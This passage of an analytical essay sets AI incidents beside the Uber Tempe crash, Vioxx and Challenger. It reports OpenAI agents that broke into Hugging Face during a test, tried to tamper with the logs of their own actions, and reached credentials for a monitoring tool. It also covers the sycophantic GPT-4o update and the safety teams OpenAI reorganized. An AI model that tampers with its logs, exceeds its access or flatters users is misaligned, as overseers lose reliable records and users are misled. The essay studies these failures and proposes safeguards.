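Frontier developers can therefore learn from failures that cause no physical damage, and in some respects they have better evidence than accident investigators usually get. Investigators could not watch the first Comet break up, but OpenAI could reread what its agents wrote as they planned each step. It also ran its product safeguards on the incident records and found that the safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

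But a developer has to search for this feedback. BP could not have missed the explosion at Texas City, whereas Anthropic missed a January intrusion for about seven months. A developer that never searches its transcripts might never learn of such incidents unless a victim traced one back to it. The victims most likely to do so are companies like Hugging Face that can investigate an intrusion, so outside complaints will tend to understate harm to everyone else.

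The models can also interfere with the evidence. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI confirms the attempts, but says none that it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. It found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. This is reassuring about the attempts OpenAI found, but a successful alteration would be the hardest kind to find, so the company's records alone can't rule one out.

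On 19 July, agents also gained access to a secrets store that held credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert that day. OpenAI's timeline does not show that they used these credentials. Plane crash investigators can lose evidence to fire or sea water, but they don't have to consider, as investigators of an AI incident do, whether the system they are studying altered its own records to pass an inspection.

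A developer should therefore keep a second copy of its logs on a system that the models under test cannot reach, and routinely compare the two copies. It could test this process by secretly altering a few entries in one copy and seeing whether anyone reports the changes. After an incident, an outside investigator could work from the second copy, which would also make it harder for staff to remove an embarrassing entry.

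## Uber's test car and OpenAI's safety teams: research or operational control

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A test can do as much harm as a finished product. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The crash also helps us judge what a company loses when it dissolves a safety team, because Uber's self-driving group did not have one.

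### A test drive on a public road

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90, and one employee sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing.

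The system detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if hard braking could no longer prevent a crash. The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. It also blamed Uber's safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk.

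Uber had removed two safeguards that might have made up for an inattentive driver. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during tests because its radar might interfere with the radar in Uber's own system. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber then gave the recording to the driver as well, partly because a new tablet made it easier and partly to run more cars.

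Each decision had a practical reason, much like the separate cost-saving measures behind the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, but nobody had the job of judging them together. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

Uber also had warnings it could have followed up. Cameras filmed the drivers, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings unless somebody reported a violation, so Uber could not have known how common phone use was.

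Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put a second employee back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also set up a separate safety department and moved the operational safety and training staff there, so they no longer worked for the people who ran the tests.

No safety team was responsible for the emergency braking or the second employee, so Uber was able to remove both without cutting any safety staff.

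### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has dissolved or reorganized most of the safety teams it has had. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the best known of them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team in looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

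*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people who said the team never got close to that share. The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. At a growing company, these readings imply very different amounts of computing power. If OpenAI's computing power had started at 100 units and doubled every year, it would have reached 800 units by the fourth year. A team with a steady 20 units would then have had 2.5 percent of the total, and one with 5 units would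 have had 0.6 percent. OpenAI could have claimed it had kept its promise in either case.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the last source is right, the case is less like the Nimrod, where an existing safety system declined, and more like Uber, which had never built one.

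Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's public criticism by promising closer testing of models under development. Kahn interpreted this as a shift away from theoretical work on controlling future models.

AGI Readiness, another team, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. Its head, Miles Brundage, who later worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team's members would move to other teams. A month earlier, OpenAI had formed Mission Alignment under Joshua Achiam to keep the company's work consistent with its aim of benefiting all humanity. OpenAI dissolved that team in February 2026 but says the staff continued similar work. Achiam became chief futurist and announced in July that he was leaving.

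In the same month, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving and that Saachi Jain had temporarily replaced him. News of the merger came out on 10 July, the day before the models broke into Hugging Face, so the merger cannot explain why staff missed warnings in May and June.

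The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which retold the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

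OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different subjects, but not on whether those people still form a team. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI knows its own structure but has an interest in denying the report, so outsiders have little basis for preferring either account.

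### What would happen if the work stopped

OpenAI's safety teams did different kinds of work, which can be sorted by what would happen if each kind stopped for a week. If operational controls stopped, something dangerous could get through within hours. Assessment tests whether a particular model has a dangerous ability or tendency, and if it stopped, the next release would have to wait or go ahead unchecked. If research stopped, nobody outside the team would notice that week.

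| Team | Main work | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–2024 | Methods for supervising AI smarter than people | Research |
| AGI Readiness, until 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and society were prepared | Research and policy advice |
| Mission Alignment, 2024–2026 | Keeping the company's work consistent with its mission | Mostly advice, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Safety systems, under Glaese since July 2026 | Training models to behave safely; tests for dangerous abilities | Research, assessment and control |
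| Preparedness, since 2023, status disputed | Tests for dangerous abilities; ways to contain them | Assessment and the design of controls |

None of the dissolved teams in the table worked mainly on operational control. Developers build many of their controls into their products and computer systems, where other staff may run them. Since May 2025, for example, Anthropic has run filters on its most capable models that check requests and answers in real time and block help with making biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It also requires a second person to authorize access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Release approvals are another control. Under OpenAI's published policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are good enough for a release. Google DeepMind's policy calls for a safety case before the company launches a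 model that has reached a capability threshold.

Work can move from research to operational control. Anthropic's researchers developed and tested its weapons filters as an experiment before the company put them into a product. Goldman writes that some of the most effective ways of stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from researchers concerned with future AI. Once such a method is in daily use, someone has to maintain it, and its inventor may not be the right person to do so. A company that dissolves a research team should therefore check whether any of its members were maintaining a control.

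### An owner for every task

Hazardous industries have a method for this kind of check, called management of change. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains it in *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003). One of its examples is a 1992 fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, which killed five people while workers were cleaning unstable sludge out of a vessel. After a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders had arranged the cleaning, and their manager was overworked.

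HSE tells employers to list everyone a reorganization will affect and every task they do, including paperwork and emergency duties outside their daily job. The employer then identifies each task's new owner, checks whether that person has the skill and time to do it, and treats any task without a new owner as a gap. HSE also recommends working through emergency scenarios to see whether the new organization could handle them, and keeping a permanent register of people and their safety tasks so that employers don't have to rebuild the list for each reorganization.

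OpenAI's public statements allow a rough version of this exercise for its Preparedness team. According to PCWPlus' *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, the team's original subjects included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, the manipulation of people, and AI systems that escape control or improve themselves.

| Task | Kind of work | Owner before | Owner OpenAI has named since |
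|---|---|---|---|
| Test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | Assessment | Preparedness | Cybersecurity leader, under Jain |
| Test whether models help with biological or chemical weapons | Assessment | Preparedness | Biological and chemical leader, under Jain |
| Test whether models can improve themselves | Assessment | Preparedness | Self-improvement leader, under Jain |
| Test whether models can manipulate people | Assessment | Preparedness, at first | None |
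| Test whether models could escape control | Assessment | Preparedness | None |
| Design ways to contain these risks | Control | Preparedness | None |
| Judge all the results together before a release | Control | Safety Advisory Group, using the team's results | None |
| Keep dangerous tests isolated | Control | Not public | None |

An empty entry in the table doesn't prove that nobody does the task. A spokesperson answering a journalist has no reason to describe the whole organization, and the Safety Advisory Group may be working as before. The gap on manipulation is probably older than the reorganization, because in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness policy. The table is mainly a list of questions that OpenAI could answer quickly by naming the person responsible for each task.

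The last two tasks depend most on cooperation between the subject leaders. If testers found a model breaking out of its isolation and leaving messages for other copies of itself the night before a launch, the cybersecurity leader might see ordinary hacking skill and the self-improvement leader might see nothing in their area, much as OpenAI's responders in June treated a similar alert as part of a hacking test. Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. That objection is much weaker if Jain or the Safety Advisory Group has the whole picture, provided they have time to look at the results together.

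Jain's workload therefore matters as much as the organization chart, and so does Glaese's position. Her job covers both research and safety, so in a dispute over a launch she may have to settle a conflict between her own responsibilities, as Baber had to on the Nimrod. After its crash, Uber did the opposite and separated its safety staff from the people who ran the tests. OpenAI's arrangement helps research because people who work beside a model's developers can study the model earlier, but Uber's seems better for approving releases and isolating tests.

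HSE also warns against making too many changes at once, because each then gets too little attention. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research, lost its head of safety systems and divided Preparedness's work among subject leaders, all while responding to its most serious incident. It may have had good reasons for each step, but an employer following HSE's advice would have spaced them out and made sure the people taking over the work were ready before the old arrangement ended.

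Some effects of a reorganization appear late, so HSE recommends further reviews six months to a year afterward. For Preparedness, that would fall between the end of January and the end of July 2027. OpenAI could then compare the number of overdue tests and the days allowed per test with figures from before the change, and reverse the change if the results were bad. British nuclear operators need the regulator's agreement before they make their most significant reorganizations. Neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act requires anything similar, so for now a developer would have to do this voluntarily.

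Preparedness's work should be subject to such checks even though researchers do it. OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, so a missing or careless test makes the decision to release it less reliable. Running the tests can also be dangerous. Uber could have described its Tempe drives as experiments, since it was collecting data to improve an unfinished system, but the drives exposed a pedestrian to that system's errors. A hacking test carries a similar risk if the model can reach the internet. Both kinds of test need someone who is responsible for safety, can stop the test, and does not depend on getting the results.

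### Questions that nobody asks

The same method would have revealed little wrong with the end of Superalignment in May 2024. Goldman reports that some of the team's members moved to teams where they could do similar work. If all of them had, and OpenAI had given every project a new owner, a list of projects and owners would have shown no gaps. The company could still have lost most of what made the team valuable.

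HSE's method assumes that an organization knows its tasks. A refinery can list its relief valves and when each is due for inspection. When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it expected the research priorities to change substantially and thought it would probably add entirely new areas. The team's most important task in 2026 might have been one that nobody had thought of in 2024. One of Kahn's sources said that a shortage of computing power had already held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and ideas that never became projects would not appear in a register of tasks.

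The Tempe crash shows how much an unasked question can matter. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's instructors knew that pedestrians did this and trained drivers to expect it. Its cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. Uber's engineers added the possibility after the crash. In a simulation of the crash with the later software, which included this and other changes, the car braked more than four seconds before impact.

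A research team is not a safeguard in the sense that an emergency brake is, though critics sometimes present OpenAI's dissolved teams as protections the company has removed. Ending Superalignment left ChatGPT's users with the same protections, because OpenAI had always described the team's work as additional to its work on the safety of current models. Listing the team with Uber's second employee or Volvo's brakes exaggerates the immediate danger and makes the criticism too easy to answer, since OpenAI can truthfully reply that its products are as safe as they were.

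Safety research also differs from operational control in that it can continue elsewhere. Within weeks of resigning, Leike joined Anthropic to work on many of the same problems. A method that he or his colleagues publish there could also protect OpenAI's users, but nobody at Anthropic can run OpenAI's release approvals. Outside research only partly replaces OpenAI's own, because outsiders can't freely study its unreleased models and few have anything like its computing power.

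A company that closes a research team could still follow one part of HSE's advice and collect informal knowledge by talking to people before they leave. It could ask each researcher which questions they would have worked on next, which experiments had failed and which requests for computing power their managers had refused. Somebody outside the old team's chain of command could keep the list and check after a year which questions anyone had worked on. Some questions would deserve to be dropped, and the list should include the reasons. Readers could then see whether managers had dropped only the questions whose answers might delay a product.

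Such a list depends on researchers being willing to raise unwelcome questions. In October 2026 three former safety researchers accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI. According to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were related to safety and said an internal investigation had found a significant breach. If the researchers are right, their former colleagues may keep their own doubts to themselves, and some may do so even if OpenAI is right, because they believe the accusation. An outside interviewer who promised confidentiality would probably get a longer list of questions than a manager would.

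## ChatGPT and vulnerable users: harm that is delayed and spread thin

Safety research protects a product's users only once it becomes a check that can delay a release. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had researchers studying how people come to rely emotionally on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the release process for new versions. That April the company released an update that made the chatbot flatter its users, and withdrew it within days.

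Users and families have since alleged much worse, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. If they are right, the harm is spread so thinly over people and time that an investigator has no accident site to examine and often no date to start from.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

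OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Nimrod's fire hazard also came from combining changes that engineers had made separately.

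The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some of the experienced staff who chat with each model before launch said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

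OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease because users had liked it in the A/B test. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the measurements ahead of the testers' judgment. The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault anyway, because it measured users' approval, and the new scoring had trained the model to win approval.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded much faster than it did to the message board in 2026, probably because millions of people could see the flattery themselves. It gave no estimate of how many users had acted on bad encouragement in the meantime.

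OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. Nearly six months later, it said it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

### Counting users in crisis

That second announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also estimated what percentage of users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the estimates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

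| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a detector looking for something rare will flag many people who are fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 in every million users are in crisis, and that a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the others. It would report about 700 people per million, or 0.07 percent, and about 300 of them would not be in crisis.

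Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, and some of them may get better advice there than they would have found alone. Estimating ChatGPT's effect would require knowing how the same people would have fared without it.

OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 65 to 80 percent less often in these conversations. This is a useful leading indicator, but OpenAI set the standard for a good answer, built the detector and published the result. Clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable.

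### What the lawsuits allege

One of the best-known private suits concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawyer blames months of encouragement from ChatGPT. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, OpenAI replied in court that, to the extent anything could be called the cause, Raine's misuse of the chatbot had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted his chats selectively and that its defense includes "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances.

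In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because makers of defective products face stricter liability. OpenAI argues that it is a service.

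On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Iowa and Arizona, sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June, and Oregon followed in November, seeking at least $2 billion (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, rushed its safety testing, and collected children's data without proper consent.

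OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants industry-wide rules. OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). That average does little to answer the allegations, because a small number of teenagers could be using ChatGPT for hours a day.

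The states are asking whether OpenAI misled the public, a question that an accident inquiry could help to answer. The answer depends largely on what OpenAI's staff knew and what the company told customers, and internal warnings are evidence of both. The families' suits also have to address what caused a particular death, which is much harder to establish.

### No crash site

Accident investigators could work backward from the April update, which had a date, a decision and a technical cause. A user's breakdown is harder to trace because it may follow months of conversation. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the signals of risk can be subtle and "spread across messages". The user's illness, family and other troubles may also have contributed, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

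The evidence for such harm therefore lies in rates, and small changes in rates are hard to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 people are hospitalized for psychosis each year, and that a product raises the rate by 10 percent, to 11. Among a billion users, the product would cause 10,000 hospitalizations a year on top of the 100,000 expected without it.

To detect the increase, a researcher could compare a group of users with a similar group of non-users. A common standard for such a study is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the product has no effect, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The observation needed in each group is then

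*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a* + *b*) / (*b* − *a*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the yearly rates without and with the product, and *n* is in person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for a year. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. The sum of the rates measures random variation, and the difference between them is the effect the researcher hopes to see. With *a* = 0.00010 and *b* = 0.00011,

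*n* = 7.84 × 0.00021 / 0.00001² ≈ 16.5 million person-years.

Groups of that size would have about 1,646 and 1,811 events, a difference of 165. Chance alone would typically make the counts differ by about 59. Larger effects are much easier to detect.

| Increase in the rate | Extra events a year among a billion users | Person-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 16.5 million |
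| 20% | 20,000 | 4.3 million |
| 50% | 50,000 | 780,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 240,000 |

A billion users accumulate 16.5 million person-years in six days, so OpenAI has more than enough users for such a study. But it seldom learns which of them fall ill, and hospitals don't know which of their patients were using ChatGPT. People who avoid chatbots may also differ from users in age, income or loneliness, and any of these could produce a 10 percent difference even if ChatGPT had no effect.

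Assigning versions at random, as in an A/B test, would remove that problem, but such tests are too small and short to detect the increase. Observing a million users for a week gives about 19,000 person-years, in which the researcher should expect two serious events with or without the increase.

A study of vulnerable users would need far fewer person-years. Suppose all 10,000 extra events fall on 1 percent of users, whose ordinary rate is already 100 per 100,000. The product then doubles their rate, and the formula gives only about 23,500 person-years in each group, one seven-hundredth of the original number. A detector like OpenAI's could help find these users if it did not flag too many others.

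Close study of individual cases would still leave doubt about the cause. In the billion-user example, the product causes one event in eleven, so an investigator who examined 110 random cases would expect it to have caused ten, but could not be sure which. A transcript can make one explanation much more plausible, but the cases that reach court are not a random sample. The overall rate can also hide harm, since it would not change if ChatGPT caused 10,000 crises and prevented 10,000 others.

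### How the risk of Vioxx came to light

Drug regulators have dealt with this kind of harm for decades. Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999 as a painkiller for arthritis. More than 80 million people used it before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Many patients were old enough to have a heart attack anyway, so a doctor could not tell whether Vioxx had caused a particular patient's heart attack.

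The first strong evidence came from the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems, but about 20 patients taking it (0.5 percent) had heart attacks, compared with four (0.1 percent) on naproxen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results in June 2000, about a year after approving the drug.

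The VIGOR researchers suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether they were right. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* recounts that warnings about heart risk appeared on the Vioxx label in April 2002. Merck did not withdraw the drug until more than four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results, when another trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx than with a placebo after 18 months of treatment.

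Merck controlled much of the evidence during that time. The published report of ADVANTAGE, another Merck trial, omitted some deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* says the report's first author later stated that Merck had written the first draft and that he had relied on the heart data it gave him. Outsiders made more progress when they could see the data. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that used unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports and found a statistically significant increase in serious cardiovascular events.

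Researchers might have settled the argument about naproxen sooner with ordinary medical records. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein et al., 2026) uses British family doctors' records, which contain both prescriptions and later illnesses. It compares 3,218 Vioxx users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18 percent higher risk than former users, and the difference became statistically significant with three years of data.

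Moslemzadeh and colleagues also compared each patient's last three months before the event with earlier periods in the same patient's life. This removes the effect of differences between people, such as age at the start or family history. The comparison showed a significant risk after only two years, but the estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about twice to eight times the normal risk. The method may also overestimate risk because the comparison periods always come earlier. If more patients are taking a new drug each month, the drug will look riskier than it is. A study of ChatGPT would face the same problem because its use is growing.

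The researchers also knew which drug and which illness to look for. Somebody monitoring ChatGPT would have to consider psychosis, suicide, bad medical advice and other possible harms. If they tested for twenty harms, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they should expect one false alarm on average even if ChatGPT caused none of them.

### What carries over from drug safety

The practice of monitoring drugs after release also applies to AI models, because some harm is too rare or too slow for any test before launch to detect. Drug regulators have relied heavily on reports from doctors and patients, but Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious reactions go unreported. These reports are especially poor at revealing an increase in a common problem, like heart attacks. Complaints to OpenAI probably miss harm too, since a person who believes a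 delusion is unlikely to complain about it.

Comparison groups carry over too, but the choice of group matters. OpenAI reported its 65 to 80 percent improvement against an earlier version of its own model, which resembles comparing Vioxx with naproxen. Such a comparison can show which is better, but not whether either is safe. OpenAI could withhold a feature, such as memory across conversations, from a randomly chosen group for several months. For rare outcomes such as hospital admissions, it would also need health records.

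Outside access to data is harder to copy than the statistics. A chat about suicidal thoughts is more revealing than a prescription, and OpenAI had good reason to file Raine's transcripts under seal. An independent body could link consenting volunteers' usage to their health records and let approved researchers study the linked data without publishing any conversations. Otherwise outsiders will depend largely on litigation, which is slow. Merck announced a $4.85 billion settlement over Vioxx in November 2007, three years after withdrawing the drug and after winning most of the cases that went to trial, according to Chemistry World's *The name Vioxx has become synonymous with disaster in the pharmaceutical industry*.

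A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 contained the same drug as one sold in 1999, so five years of records covered one product. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Two years of data on ChatGPT would mix many versions, and the riskiest might have been in use for only a few days. Researchers would do better to study features that persist across versions, such as memory or the degree of sycophancy, and to record which version each user had.

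Vioxx patients also took a known dose. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a chatbot, because an hour of homework help is a different exposure from an hour discussing a conspiracy. Length of use may be a rough substitute. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clearly higher risk only in patients who had taken Vioxx continuously for more than three months. A study of ChatGPT could separate brief users from people who return to the same worrying subject for months.

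### Acting on unease

Drug safety offers little help before launch with a problem like the April update, in which OpenAI failed to act on a warning. Accident research is more useful for that kind of failure. OpenAI's managers had good test results and a few uneasy testers, much as BP's managers had a record-low injury rate and a list of vapor clouds. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) drew a similar lesson after the drug's withdrawal and called for processes to follow up suspicions of serious harm.

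Testers' suspicions can be wrong. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates that caused no trouble, and a company that stopped for every doubt might never release anything. But it can investigate a doubt before deciding whether to release. Testers who felt something was off could write down examples, and a colleague could turn them into a test within a day or two. To check for sycophancy, the colleague could show the model the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and see whether its assessment changed.

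If nobody can turn the doubt into a test, the company could release the update first to volunteers who know it is experimental, a step OpenAI said it would sometimes take. It should also record every doubt, the decision and the outcome. After a few dozen releases, managers would know how often testers' doubts had been right, and an auditor could see how often the company had launched despite them.

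## Challenger and AI safety policies: relaxed limits or better knowledge

The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no measurement to support this, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, were in a similar position on the evening of 27 January 1986. They believed the next morning would be too cold for a safe launch but could not prove it. Their managers approved the launch, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

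Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the Challenger accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She traced the launch to more than four years of smaller decisions, most of them made by careful engineers following NASA's rules. AI developers have also relaxed their written safety limits one revision at a time. They may be repeating NASA's mistake or correcting limits they set when they knew less.

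### How NASA came to accept erosion

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint. Putty kept the burning gas away from the rings, and the second ring backed up the first. The designers expected no erosion of either ring.

| Flight | What engineers found afterward | How the organization responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inch | Engineers blamed flaws in the putty and changed how workers applied it |
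| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Engineers accepted up to 0.090 inch, because a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two joints after a launch at 53°F | Thiokol called this "not desirable" but acceptable |
| April 1985 | Gas had burned 0.171 inch into one ring and reached its backup | NASA's booster manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

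Tests had shown that the joint could flex open under pressure, so in December 1982 NASA also stopped counting on the second ring as a backup. Its rules required a backup for such a critical part, and in March 1983 an official waived that requirement.

In Vaughan's account, nobody hid these decisions from reviewers. Each one rested on tests and a formal review, and each became the starting point for the next. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected the reasoning behind the decisions. He argued that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so erosion showed that something was wrong, and the rubber that remained was not a safety margin.

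### The evening meeting

Thiokol's engineers in Utah advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The overnight forecast was in the twenties. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager who had waived the launch constraint, objected that no such limit existed and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to contradict the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned in a memo six months earlier that a seal failure could cost lives, could say only that cold was "away from goodness".

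Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about half an hour. The most senior of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it had to prove that it was not ready.

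Vaughan did not think the participants were breaking rules when they reversed the burden of proof. NASA's culture required engineers to support their arguments with numbers, and these engineers were asking for a new limit the night before a launch, using evidence their own company had discounted a year earlier. She also found structural secrecy, in that Mulloy and his colleagues considered the dispute settled at their level and did not mention it to the officials who made the final decision to launch.

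Better numbers were available that night. The engineers' charts covered only the flights with damaged seals. The commission looked at all 24 earlier flights and found damage to the joints between segments after all four launches at 63°F or below, but after only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would have been scattered at random, and the chance of their including all four of the coldest would have been

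C(20, 3) / C(24, 7) = 1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.3 percent.

This calculation benefits from hindsight because it tests only the explanation that turned out to be right. But Thiokol and NASA had every number in it before the launch.

### Whether the managers knew

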